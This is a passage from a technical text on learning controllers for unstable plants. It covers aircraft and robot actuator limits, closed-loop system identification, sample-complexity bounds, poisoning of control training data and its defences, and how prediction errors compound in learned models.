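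The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was a more serious case. It was so unstable at some speeds that p reached 6 radians per second, which doubles a pitching deviation every 0.12 seconds. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. He found that the peak of |S| could not be lower than about 1.75 if the loop had to perform well up to 3 radians per second. The military specification required a phase margin of 45 degrees, which is the extra phase lag the loop should tolerate at the frequency where its gain is 1. Stein's best design of this shape reached 35 degrees. Several teams had argued for years over whose controller was at fault, and the aircraft flew only after it was exempted from the specification.

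A NASA re-analysis supports Stein's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer examined detailed linear models of the X-29 and kept Stein's figure of 40 radians per second for the available bandwidth. Stein had attributed this limit to the bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers. Grauer found that the bending began only at about 70 radians per second, and traced the limit to an actuator that lagged above 20 radians per second, a lag the controller partly corrected. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller as well as the hardware, whereas Stein had claimed that the hardware alone fixed it. In one of the models, an extra delay of about 43 milliseconds would use up the phase margin of 35 degrees.

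Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft that is about half as unstable. Estimates based on its hardware put the peak of |S| too low, although a direct calculation showed acceptable margins. Grauer concluded that the integral is useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for setting them in a design.

Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. In learned control, model error can reduce the available bandwidth further. If the training data are informative only up to 15 radians per second, the designer cannot rely on the model above that frequency, even if the hardware would allow 40.

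### Limits on the input

Everything so far assumes that the plant receives the input the controller asks for. Real actuators saturate, and for an unstable plant this limits where recovery is possible. Take

x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1

When x is positive, the strongest correction changes it to 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 10. The same limit applies on the negative side, so the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the available inputs can bring the plant back, is every x between −10 and 10. Full correction brings the state to zero in 25 steps from 9 and in 49 steps from 9.9. At exactly 10, full correction only holds the state constant, and from 10.1 the state grows without limit whatever the controller does.

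Suppose an engineer records this plant while x stays within 3 of zero and u within 0.5, and fits a linear model. The fit is perfect, with a = 1.1 and b = 1. In the model, a controller with a gain of 0.6 halves the deviation at each step, so x goes from 12 to 6 to 3. On the plant, the controller commands −7.2 but the actuator delivers only −1, so x goes to 12.2 and then 12.42. Neither the recorded data nor the model's prediction error would have revealed this problem.

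Disturbances and delays shrink the recoverable set. If random disturbances of up to 0.3 can oppose the correction at every step, only states below 7 are sure to be recoverable. If commands take three steps to arrive and none is in transit, the state grows by a third before the first correction acts, so it must start below about 7.5 to be recoverable. A safety filter designed as if its corrections took effect at once can therefore intervene too late.

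Many actuators also have a rate limit, a maximum speed at which they can move. A control surface limited to 60 degrees a second can follow a swing of 10 degrees at up to 6 radians per second, but a swing of 20 degrees at only up to 3. Stein therefore treats a rate limit as a loss of available bandwidth that affects only large movements. In his simulation of the X-29's controller with rate limits, small commands produced a large overshoot that settled, but slightly larger ones drove the surfaces to their maximum speed and the aircraft diverged.

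A prototype of the Swedish JAS-39 Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed while landing on 2 February 1989. The official findings were not out when Stein lectured, but press reports blamed control laws that became unstable once the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Those laws had been redesigned by the time of the lecture. Engineers used conventional flight models for both aircraft, not learned ones, but the same limits apply to any controller that has to stabilise such a plant.

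### Actuators and delays in legged robots

Walking robots fall over without control, and most learned walking policies are trained in simulators, so a delay or torque limit missing from the simulator quickly becomes apparent. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) identifies actuators as a dominant source of modelling error. A simulated motor can produce whatever torque the policy commands, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that a real motor acts as a low-pass filter, which follows slow commands and smooths out fast ones.

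Tan and colleagues trained policies for the Minitaur, a small robot with eight motors that drive its legs directly. With policies trained in the standard simulator, the real robot fell immediately. The simulator's position control forced each motor to satisfy its command by the end of the time step, so high gains that would make a real motor oscillate were stable in simulation. They replaced this position control with a textbook motor model, but the robot still sank to its feet or could not lift them. In a real motor, torque levels off as the current rises, and adding this curve to the model made the simulated motor match the real one.

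They measured latency by sending a motor a brief spike and timing the reported movement. The latency was 3 milliseconds for the robot's microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 for the computer that ran the neural network. With both corrections in the simulator, the policy learned to gallop, reaching 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot.

In a more careful comparison, Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three setups, then ran the best three from each setup on the robot, three times each. Controllers trained in the standard simulator did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. Those trained in the corrected simulator performed about equally well in both. Leaving out either the motor model or the latency made the controllers fail on the robot.

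This approach depended on motors simple enough to describe with a formula. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, worked with ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot whose 12 actuators contain springs. They trained one policy with ideal actuators and another with a detailed analytical model tuned for more than a week. Both policies made the legs shake violently, and the robot fell before completing a step. Hwangbo and colleagues suspected poorly modelled delays, which in these actuators vary with the size of the movement.

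They learned a model of the actuator and kept conventional physics for the rest of the body. A small neural network predicted each joint's torque from its current position error and velocity and from the same measurements 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier, which supplied the missing state variables. They collected the data in less than four minutes, with the feet moving at 1 to 25 cycles a second. When the data lacked a wide range of frequencies, the learned model produced unnatural oscillations even in simulation.

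On data from the finished walking policies, the network's typical torque error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for the ideal actuator model. The network's error had been 0.74 on data like those used for training, so it grew when the policies moved the joints in new ways, but not enough to matter here. The robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation and a previous record of 1.2. Because the training procedure was otherwise the same, these results are strong evidence that the actuator model made the difference, but they don't separate the effect of delay from that of other actuator errors.

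Later work has spread to robots that lack ANYmal's torque sensors or run much closer to their limits. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. In their first deployments, the measured torque was lower than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly and the joints overshot. They added a 5-millisecond delay to the simulation, based on measurements, and fitted joint friction and the way torque falls with speed by matching simulated motion to recorded motion. With the resulting policies, Spot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times its standard controller's maximum speed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the actuator model, because the standard controller differs in other ways too.

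Mechanical play also matters. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) compares policies for the humanoid BRUCE, trained with and without backlash (looseness between moving parts) and flexing in the leg mechanism. The policies trained without these effects were brittle on the robot. Those trained with them lifted a foot and stepped earlier when disturbed, although this comparison was only qualitative. For a wheeled humanoid, *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) reports that adding measured friction and latency brought simulated joint movements much closer to the real ones. Significant torque errors remained, partly because the robot estimates torque from motor current.

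At very high speeds the main omission is a torque limit. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a 36.5-kilogram robot called BlackPanther2 with a more exact motor model. A motor's voltage has two components, v_q, which drives the torque-producing current, and v_d, which arises at right angles to it when the motor spins under load. The supply limits them together:

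v_d² + v_q² ≤ V²

Simpler motor models set the d-axis voltage v_d to zero and so overestimate the torque available at high speed. A policy trained with such a model learns to rely on torque that the motor cannot produce. When the hardware cuts the torque off, the robot loses power and pitches back and forth.

With the full method, the robot reached 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors, where it ran 100 metres in 11.67 seconds. To test the motor model's contribution, Tao and colleagues ran each policy in a second simulator with realistic limits. The full method reached 12.4 metres per second, a version without v_d reached 11.7, and one whose torque limit did not depend on speed reached 11.0 and rocked more. They report no comparison on the robot, so the hardware results don't show how much of the speed is due to the motor model.

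How much detail a simulator needs depends on the task, as the small-gain test would suggest. According to *Contact-UAN*, simple actuator models may be enough for slow movements, while efficient running, jumping and landing depend on accurate forces.

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to change the plant. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between a real and a simulated joint as multiplicative uncertainty, P = (1 + ΔP) P_sim. For one of the paper's servos, the listed parameters imply that the real joint responds about 3.5 times as strongly as the simulated one to slow torques, and 6.6 times as strongly to fast ones. The relative error is therefore at least 250%, while the small-gain test allows only about 100% at low frequencies, where T is close to 1.

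Yamamori and colleagues put a fast feedback controller K on each joint to make it behave like the simulated one, instead of correcting the simulator. This shrinks the error in the joint's response from ΔP to ΔP/(1 + PK). On a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight, the hand's average deviation from the simulated path was 1.3 millimetres, compared with 37 for the servos' factory controller and 4.7 for a simple hand-tuned one. A humanoid also walked with this method, but they did not compare it with an alternative on that robot. The method works only while the motor can follow the simulated joint, because feedback cannot supply speed or torque that the motor lacks. The joint controllers also need their own stability margins against whatever their simple motor model leaves out. Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in the 1980s that such omissions can destabilise even adaptive controllers with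 a proof of stability.

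## Training data that do not reveal the unstable behaviour

A model can have the right form and still be wrong about the plant's stability if the data do not determine its parameters. This is a particular danger with unstable plants. Without a controller, the state grows until it reaches a physical limit, so engineers have to keep a controller running while they record data. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, give drones, robots and biological systems that cannot be separated from their natural regulation as examples of such plants. The better the controller works, the less the instability shows in the data.

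### What data from one controller leave open

Take the plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 again, and suppose the controller u(k) = −0.5 x(k) runs while an engineer records data. Apart from noise, every step follows x(k+1) = 0.7 x(k). An engineer who fits the model x(k+1) = â x(k) + b̂ u(k) to this record can determine only the combination

â − 0.5 b̂ = 0.7

because u is always −0.5 times x. The true values (1.2, 1) satisfy this equation, but so do (0.7, 0) and (1.7, 2), and all three models have exactly the same prediction error. Recording for longer does not help. Random pushes on the plant don't help either, since they change x and u in the same proportion.

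The model (0.7, 0) implies that deviations shrink by 30% a step with the controller off, when in fact they grow by 20%. When several models fit the data equally well, least-squares software often chooses the one with the smallest coefficients, which here is (0.56, −0.28). That model is also stable, and its input coefficient has the wrong sign. The gain that removes the model's deviation in one step is −2, which on the real plant multiplies the deviation by 3.2 each step. The model (1.7, 2) happens to do less harm, because its one-step gain of 0.85 multiplies the real plant's deviation by 0.35 each step and so keeps the plant stable.

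The ambiguity grows with more states. Faradonbeh and colleagues point out that data recorded under a fixed feedback matrix K determine only A − BK. For a plant with three states and two inputs, A and B have 15 unknown entries, and models that fit the data equally well can differ in six independent ways.

Changing the controller during the experiment removes the ambiguity. With a gain of 0.9, the example plant follows x(k+1) = 0.3 x(k), which adds the equation â − 0.9 b̂ = 0.3. Only â = 1.2 and b̂ = 1 satisfy both this equation and the earlier one. Faradonbeh and colleagues propose using several randomly drawn feedback matrices. Some of these may fail to stabilise the plant, so their theory also covers data from unstable loops. In such data, variation along the growing directions increases exponentially, while variation along the others increases only in proportion to time. The classical accuracy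 proofs do not hold under this imbalance, but Faradonbeh and colleagues show that least squares still works except in a special class of plants.

### Adding a test signal

The more common remedy is to keep the controller and add a known test signal r to its command:

u(k) = −0.5 x(k) + r(k)

The plant then follows x(k+1) = 0.7 x(k) + b r(k), so its response to r determines b, and the equation above then gives a.

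Engineers call data persistently exciting if they vary enough in every direction to determine the model. For a linear model with one state, let φ(k) be the vector (x(k), u(k)). The definition that Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, use requires a window length T and a positive number α such that, over every window of T steps,

average of φ(k) φ(k)ᵀ ≥ α I

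In other words, the average square of φ's component in any direction must be at least α. The combination 0.5x + u equals the test signal r, so without a test signal it is zero at every step and no positive α meets this condition.

The weaker the test signal r, the more data the engineer needs. If the noise has standard deviation σ_w and r is random with standard deviation σ_r, the typical error in b̂ after N steps is about σ_w / (σ_r √N). A test signal as strong as the noise gives an error of about 0.1 after 100 steps, while one a tenth as strong needs about 10,000 steps for the same accuracy.

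Methods that compute inputs directly from recorded trajectories usually rely on a different definition, which *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) states in terms of rank. The input is persistently exciting of order q if, in the matrix whose columns are the runs of q consecutive inputs, no row is a linear combination of the others. For a controllable plant with n states, order n + 1 is enough to determine A and B from noise-free measurements of the state. With four states and two inputs, that takes only 14 samples. But an input of a millionth of a volt can meet this condition as easily as an input of one volt, so with noisy measurements the rank alone is a poor guide to how well the data determine A and B.

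A test signal added to reveal the plant's behaviour also disturbs the plant. In the example, a test signal as strong as the noise increases the typical deviation by 41%. The signal also uses part of the actuator's range and, like any other disturbance, shrinks the recoverable set, unless the software switches it off near the set's edge. The same trade-off applies to a controller that keeps learning during operation, because good control removes the variation needed to learn its model.

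Nonlinear plants have no equally simple test. Random inputs make the plant more likely to visit an informative range of states, but the data can still cover the states near one operating point well and contain nothing about another.

### Disturbances that look like dynamics

Feedback can also bias the model, even when the inputs vary enough to excite the plant's dynamics. When a car climbs a hill, it slows down and the cruise controller opens the throttle. If nobody recorded the slope, the data show an open throttle together with a falling speed, and a flexible model may learn that opening the throttle slows the car.

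A plant with no memory of its own isolates the effect:

x(k+1) = u(k) + d(k)

Here d is a slowly changing disturbance whose correlation from one step to the next is 0.9, and the controller is again u = −0.5x + r. Suppose the designer knows that a is zero and fits only b, whose true value is 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives b̂ = −1.45 without a test signal, 0.79 with a random test signal of the same standard deviation as d, and 0.94 with one twice as large. If the inputs had come from a prerecorded list instead of a controller, the estimate would approach 1, because the inputs would be unrelated to d.

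Boroujeni and colleagues divide the methods for such data into three families. One family, direct identification, fits a model from the recorded input u to the output, as though there were no feedback. For linear plants, the model converges to the true plant if the designer has an accurate model of the disturbance, but real disturbances are often too complex to model accurately. Another family, joint methods, estimates the plant and the controller together. These methods don't need an accurate disturbance model, but with limited data their estimates can vary enormously from one data set to the next.

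Indirect identification starts from the test signal, which the designer generated and which is therefore unrelated to the disturbance. It first fits the closed loop's response to r, then uses the known controller to work out the plant. For the unstable plant with a = 1.2, the first step gives

x(k+1) = 0.7 x(k) + r(k)

Since r = u + 0.5x, substitution gives x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k). The calculation recovers the unstable plant from a fit to a stable response, but it requires an accurate record of the controller. If the engineer wrongly recorded a gain of 0.4, the same calculation would give a = 1.1.

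### Indirect identification with neural networks

Boroujeni and colleagues extended this substitution to nonlinear plants and controllers. They train a neural network S whose structure keeps it stable whatever its weights, and build the plant model from S and a copy of the controller K:

ŷ = S(u − K(ŷ))

When there is no noise, connecting this model to the real controller makes the two copies of K cancel, so r drives S. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* proves that K stabilises every such model, provided that K is itself stable and its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the measurements. It also proves that each plant that K can stabilise corresponds to exactly one S.

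For linear plants, the indirect version converges to the true plant whatever the frequency content of the noise, provided that r is informative and unrelated to the noise and that the network can represent the true response. For nonlinear plants, a bias remains because the controller feeds measurement noise back into the plant. When the noise is small, this bias is roughly proportional to the square of the noise level. In direct identification, by contrast, the input and the noise are related to first order.

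The 2026 paper tested four methods on a simulated plant, x(k+1) = 3x(k) + tanh(x(k)) + u(k), whose small deviations roughly quadruple at each step without control. Each method went through 40 training runs. The indirect network reproduced the instability. A generic network trained on the recorded inputs failed to reproduce it in every run, and the data-collection controller did not stabilise 25% of its models, although it stabilised the real plant. A direct version of the new method also failed to reproduce the instability in every run, even though K stabilised all of its models. A model can therefore be compatible with the existing controller and still wrongly predict that the plant is stable without it, as the model (0.7, 0) does.

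The direct methods failed because their training simulated each candidate model on the recorded inputs without feedback. An unstable model's predictions soon grow very large in such a simulation unless the model is almost exactly right. When safeguards such as shorter simulations early in training were used, the training settled on stable models. The fourth method simulated a generic network in a loop with the known controller, K. This network could represent the instability, but one of its 40 models remained unstable under K.

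A second test used a simulated robot moving in a plane, with only its position measured. A perfect prediction scored 100, and one no better than the trajectory's average scored 0. With a weak test signal and no noise, the direct version of the new method scored −28 when its model was simulated without feedback, although the model behaved well with feedback. Making the test signal at least five times as strong removed the difference between the methods. With a strong test signal, raising the standard deviation of slowly varying noise from 0.1 to 2 lowered the direct version's score from 82.9 to −7.0 and the indirect version's from 86.7 to 60.9. The direct model's errors were correlated with the noise, as expected if it had learned some of the noise as dynamics.

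For small data sets, the paper also derives an upper limit on the average prediction loss in new runs. At 95% confidence, the limit includes an allowance of about 15% of the largest possible loss with 64 recorded runs, and more than 100% with only one. The limit applies only to new runs with the same controller and the same kind of test signal. Both tests were simulations in which the designer knew the data-collection controller exactly.

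### Plants that need exponentially many samples

Even with a free choice of test signal, some plants are very hard to learn to stabilise. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, prove this with a pair of plants in which the input reaches the first state only through a chain of others:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) ± μ x₂(k) + w(k)

x₂(k+1) = μ x₃(k), and so on up to xₙ(k+1) = μ u(k)

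The number μ lies between 0 and 1. One plant has the plus sign and the other the minus sign. Without control, noise accumulates in x₁, and feedback can correct it only through x₂. A controller that stabilises one plant pushes x₁ the wrong way in the other, so the data have to reveal the sign. But each link weakens the input. With ten states and μ = 0.5, an input is 1/512 of its original size when it reaches x₂, while the noise acts on x₁ at full strength.

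The difficulty depends on the controllability index κ, the smallest number of steps in which the inputs can steer the state anywhere. In the example, κ equals n. If the inputs have average power σ_u² and the noise has variance 1, any method that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on every plant with this index and links no weaker than μ needs

N σ_u² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

With μ = 0.5, unit input power and a 5% chance of failure, this means at least 243 samples for κ = 5, about 249,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20. If the actuator could deliver inputs ten times as large, these numbers would fall by a factor of 100.

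Tsiamis and colleagues also show that this growth does not occur if no link in the chain is weaker than some fixed μ and κ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. A plant with 20 states and ten inputs, for example, can have an index κ of only two. Under these conditions, random inputs, least squares and a robust controller design are enough, and the number of samples they need grows only polynomially with the number of states. If a link can be arbitrarily weak, no finite number of samples is enough, even for two states.

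This is a worst-case result. An engineer who knows from physics which way x₂ pushes x₁ doesn't need data to find the sign. The proof also relies on noise that acts only on the first state, and Tsiamis and colleagues leave open whether stabilisation can be as hard when noise excites every state. They allow such noise in a related result about learning while the plant runs. The difficulty there is instead that a long chain of integrators amplifies every input and disturbance so much that exploration greatly degrades performance, and the performance lost to learning can again grow exponentially with κ.

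### Corrupted training data

The recorded data in the cases so far were accurate. Sensor faults, labelling mistakes or deliberate tampering, known as data poisoning, can introduce errors that no test signal in the original experiment prevents.

Russo and Proutiere studied how altered data affect a method that tunes a controller directly from recorded inputs and outputs, using a simulated flexible transmission. They changed the inputs by at most 20% of their overall size and the outputs by at most 5.7%. Random changes to the inputs had little effect. Changes chosen to harm the controller destabilised up to 88.9% of 512 simulated loops when the original experiment used a random, exciting input, and up to 47.1% when it used a single step.

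Good excitation therefore did not protect the controller, although Russo and Proutiere prove that the more exciting the data, the less a given small alteration can shift the controller's parameters. They simulated only one plant and designed the alterations to increase the tuning error, not to cause instability, so their simulations don't show that excitation generally makes tampering worse.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for linear plants, corrupted data can lead to a controller that destabilises the real plant. This holds whichever method the designer uses to compute a stabilising linear feedback, even if the original experiment was persistently exciting. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, the design software reported success, but the real loop diverged. In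 one version of the altered record, the values grew far larger than the true ones within a few steps, so comparing them with the reactor's physical limits might have exposed the corruption.

Checking the data set alone cannot rule out tampering. Shinohara and colleagues show that a clean record from one plant can be identical to a corrupted record from another, much as the same closed-loop data fit both (0.7, 0) and (1.7, 2). If an attacker can change some recorded outputs arbitrarily, those records cannot improve any worst-case guarantee, and the designer cannot guarantee limits on those outputs. These results assume an unrestricted attacker. Detection may be possible under narrower assumptions, and *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) studies it with statistical tests.

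The defences therefore use trusted information from outside the training data. For controllers that imitate recorded behaviour, *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of vetted trajectories. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from the full training set, and uses the classifier's scores to reduce the weight of trajectories that look corrupted. The method requires no knowledge of how the corruption arose, but the vetted set must be clean.

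Shinohara and colleagues' controller starts with only the protected records and adds a small test signal. Once the live measurements are varied enough, it learns how the unprotected outputs depend on the protected ones, reconstructs the corrupted part of the record and begins to use all the outputs.

The defence was tested on a simulated cart balancing a pendulum, with the recorded cart speed corrupted. A standard data-driven controller diverged in all 20 trials, although it included a regularisation term meant to handle imperfect data. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets but repeatedly broke the speed limit. The full defence broke the limit slightly at the start and then respected it. Its test signal was at most 0.0001, against an input limit of 5, but such a small signal was enough only because the simulation had no noise. The defence also assumes that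 the live sensors are trustworthy and that the protected outputs are enough to work out the whole state.

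## How the controller moves the plant away from its training data

Even an accurate record of a well-excited plant covers only the states the plant visited during the recording. A controller built from that record acts differently from the one running at the time, so it takes the plant to other states, where the learned model may be badly wrong.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies this problem on a plant simple enough to follow by hand. It represents one joint of a wearable robot, with x as the angle in radians:

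x(k+1) = 1.05 x(k) + 0.15 x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k)

Suppose an engineer records data under a gentle controller that keeps x within 0.3 of zero. In that range the cubic term is at most about 0.004, a sixth of the noise's standard deviation, so a fitted model will be close to 1.05x + u and will predict very well. Under this model, the controller u = −0.6x multiplies the deviation by 0.45 at each step.

The engineer then uses this controller for larger movements. At x = 2 the cubic term is 1.2, so the model predicts a next state of 0.9, but the plant goes to 2.1. The model's error is larger at 2.1, so the next correction falls further short, and the plant moves on to 2.33, 2.96 and 5.21. From 1.8, the same controller would have brought the joint back to zero. The boundary between these two outcomes is at about 1.91, but the data contain no sign of it.

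### How prediction errors build up

A planner looks more than one step ahead by using a rollout, in which it feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting state. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on training models of quadrotors, points out that every later step then starts from a state that earlier errors have already shifted.

Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state x̂(k) and the true state x(k) when model and plant receive the same inputs. The next error has two parts:

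x̂(k+1) − x(k+1) = [f̂(x̂(k), u(k)) − f(x̂(k), u(k))] + [f(x̂(k), u(k)) − f(x(k), u(k))]

The first bracket is the model's one-step error at the predicted state. Call its largest size ε. The second bracket is the difference in how the plant itself would respond from the predicted state and from the true one. If one step of the plant never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor L, called a Lipschitz constant, this part is at most L e(k). So

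e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + ε

If the rollout starts from the true state, the error is at most ε after one step, (1 + L)ε after two and (1 + L + L²)ε after three. After n steps,

e(n) ≤ ε (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply nε when L = 1. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves this by induction and adds a term Lⁿ e(0) for an error in the starting state. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had earlier derived a similar bound for plants with random behaviour.

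| L | Bound after 20 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 20ε | 100ε |
| 1.05 | 33ε | 2,600ε |
| 1.2 | 190ε | 410,000,000ε |

The bound is a worst case, since errors at different steps can partly cancel. But a linear plant with one state reaches the bound exactly if L is the plant's growth factor and the model errs by ε in the same direction at every step. The bound can be far too pessimistic for a stable plant whose deviations grow for a while before they shrink, because L is then above 1.

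*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version of the bound in which ε must limit the model's error at every state and input that the rollouts visit. The training error can't be used for ε because it is an average over recorded states, and the rollouts may drift away from those states.

### What the bound means for unstable plants

For an unstable plant, a better model extends the useful length of a rollout only slightly. Halving ε adds about 14 steps if L is 1.05, and fewer than four if L is 1.2. This matters less for MPC, where the rollout only has to be accurate over the planning horizon. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, report that most MPC with learned models plans 20 to 30 steps ahead.

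Feedback inside the rollout helps much more. If the inputs come from a controller that reacts to the predicted state, L becomes the stretching factor of the closed loop. For the earlier plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1, a gain of 0.7 lowers L from 1.2 to 0.5, and the rollout error never exceeds 2ε. A model that is useless for predicting an unstable plant under a fixed list of inputs can therefore still predict it well under a stabilising controller, as long as ε stays small.

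The same arithmetic shows when the real loop stays near its data. Let λ be the factor by which the controller shrinks deviations in the model, and ε(r) the largest one-step error under that controller at any deviation up to r. From a deviation of at most r, the plant's next deviation is at most λr + ε(r), so the plant stays within r if

ε(r) ≤ (1 − λ) r

For Lippi's joint without noise, this condition is 0.15r³ ≤ 0.55r, which gives the boundary of 1.91. The engineer's data cover ε(r) only up to r = 0.3, so applying the condition beyond that requires an assumption about the plant.

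Lambert and colleagues tested how rollout error depends on stability by training neural networks on simulated linear plants with three states. For stable plants, the error soon levelled off, though it grew as the eigenvalues approached the edge of instability. For unstable plants, it diverged too fast to plot. Much of the error was an artefact of the setup, which gave each trajectory a new random input matrix that no model could have learned. Setting the inputs to zero cut the error about a hundredfold, but the error curves kept a similar shape.

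A low one-step error can therefore be misleading. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several learned models and found that one had a relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially over long rollouts. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) used a network to adjust the parameters of a physical model of a simulated pendulum with backlash. Over 2.5-second rollouts, the error was 28.8 when training minimised only one-step error and 0.63 when the network was trained on long sequences. A model with constant parameters had an error of 0.67.

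The controller still failed to swing the pendulum upright with any of these three models. It succeeded every time with a fourth, which also predicted how the parameters would change over the planning horizon and had an error of 0.45.

Predicting a distant state in a single step also avoids the build-up. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that this removes the repeated multiplication by L but that the function the model must learn gets harder as the horizon grows. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

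For robots that steer by camera, even a perfect rollout may not show that the plant is diverging. Their models usually compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict only those numbers. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a common training objective can reach its minimum while the compression discards every unstable direction of the plant. If the remaining directions evolve independently of the discarded ones, the one-step error is zero. A controller can then bring all the model's numbers to zero while the plant diverges.

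As a remedy, Toso and colleagues also train the model to infer, from the first and last compressed states of a sequence, which inputs the plant received in between. This makes the compression less likely to discard directions that the inputs can influence. In two linear examples, one of them a cart balancing a pole, controllers based on this extended objective stabilised the plant, while those based on the standard objective failed to do so.

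### A frozen network outside its training range

Lippi's own experiment on the joint began with a conventional controller that reacts to the tracking error and its rate of change. The controller tracked a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 for five cycles (150 samples), and Lippi trained a small neural network on the residuals. The network's mean squared error on the calibration data was 0.0001. Lippi then froze the network, used its output to correct the controller's commands, and had the joint track a large-amplitude wave.

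The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs with different random noise, even though the conventional controller meant to keep it stable was active throughout and the added network had an excellent training score.

Lippi reports average tracking errors only for the other 36 runs:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
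| With a network that keeps learning, updates limited | 0.004 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With a network that learns too fast, updates unlimited | 19.3 |

In these runs the frozen network reduced the error by 40%, but the table leaves out every run in which the network failed. The table alone therefore does not show that adding the network was an improvement.

The selection also limits what the results show about continued learning. With limited updates, the learning network tracked far better than the frozen one, but the table does not show how it did in the 64 runs where the frozen network diverged. The average for slow learning is hard to interpret because the variance across runs is 14, so one or two very bad runs may account for most of the average. Fast, unlimited learning gave a typical error of about 4.4 radians, in a simulation that stops the joint at 5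 radians.

To test whether the bias that feedback introduces into training data caused the failures, Lippi fitted another model with a method that removes the bias, and froze it too. The tracking error was 0.212, about the same as with no network, and the amplitude of the movement was off by 48%. Removing the bias could not help much because the calibration data contained almost no trace of the cubic term. A classical adaptive controller without a neural network had an error of only 0.006.

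Lippi's mathematical analysis applies only near the operating point. There, if the network's command is off by δ, the joint settles about δ/(1 − φ) from where it should be, where φ is the factor by which the closed loop multiplies a deviation at each step. With φ = 0.45, the shift is bounded at about 1.8δ. The divergence began when such shifts took the joint to angles where the cubic term dominated. The simulation covers a single joint, and the nonlinearity was deliberately left out of the training data, so the 64% shows that the mechanism can be severe but not how often it occurs in practice.

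### Collecting data where the new controller goes

The most direct remedy, long used by engineers, is to run the new controller, record what happens and refit the model. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds even if no model in the chosen class matches the plant exactly.

They first analysed the usual procedure, which fits the model once. Let J be a controller's expected total cost on the real plant, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. Then, for any other controller used as a comparison,

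J(new) ≤ J(comparison) + ε_plan + ½ (c_new + c_comparison) M ε

ε is the average prediction error on the training distribution, and ε_plan is the amount by which the comparison controller outperforms the new one in the model. M is γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of the cost per step. c_new is the largest ratio, over all state-input pairs, of how often the new controller visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the training data. If 0.1% of the data come from a region where the new controller spends 10% of its time, c_new is at least 100. If none of the data come from that region, c_new is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

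Ross and Bagnell show that this bound is tight, meaning that some plants and models reach it. The factor c_comparison is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee to match a controller that operates where there are hardly any data. But c_new is a serious drawback, because the designer doesn't know the new controller before fitting the model, and planning may even steer the plant into poorly recorded regions if the model underestimates their cost. Spreading the data evenly over all states and inputs limits c_new, but the amount of data needed then grows with the size of that space.

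Their algorithm, a version of data aggregation or DAgger, repeats four steps:

1. Compute a controller from the current model.
2. Collect half of the new data by running that controller, and the other half from a fixed exploration source, such as an expert's flights.
3. Add the new data to everything collected so far.
4. Refit the model to the whole collection.

The factor c_new then disappears. After enough rounds, the best controller in the sequence satisfies

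J(best) ≤ J(comparison) + ε_plan + c_comparison M ε_class

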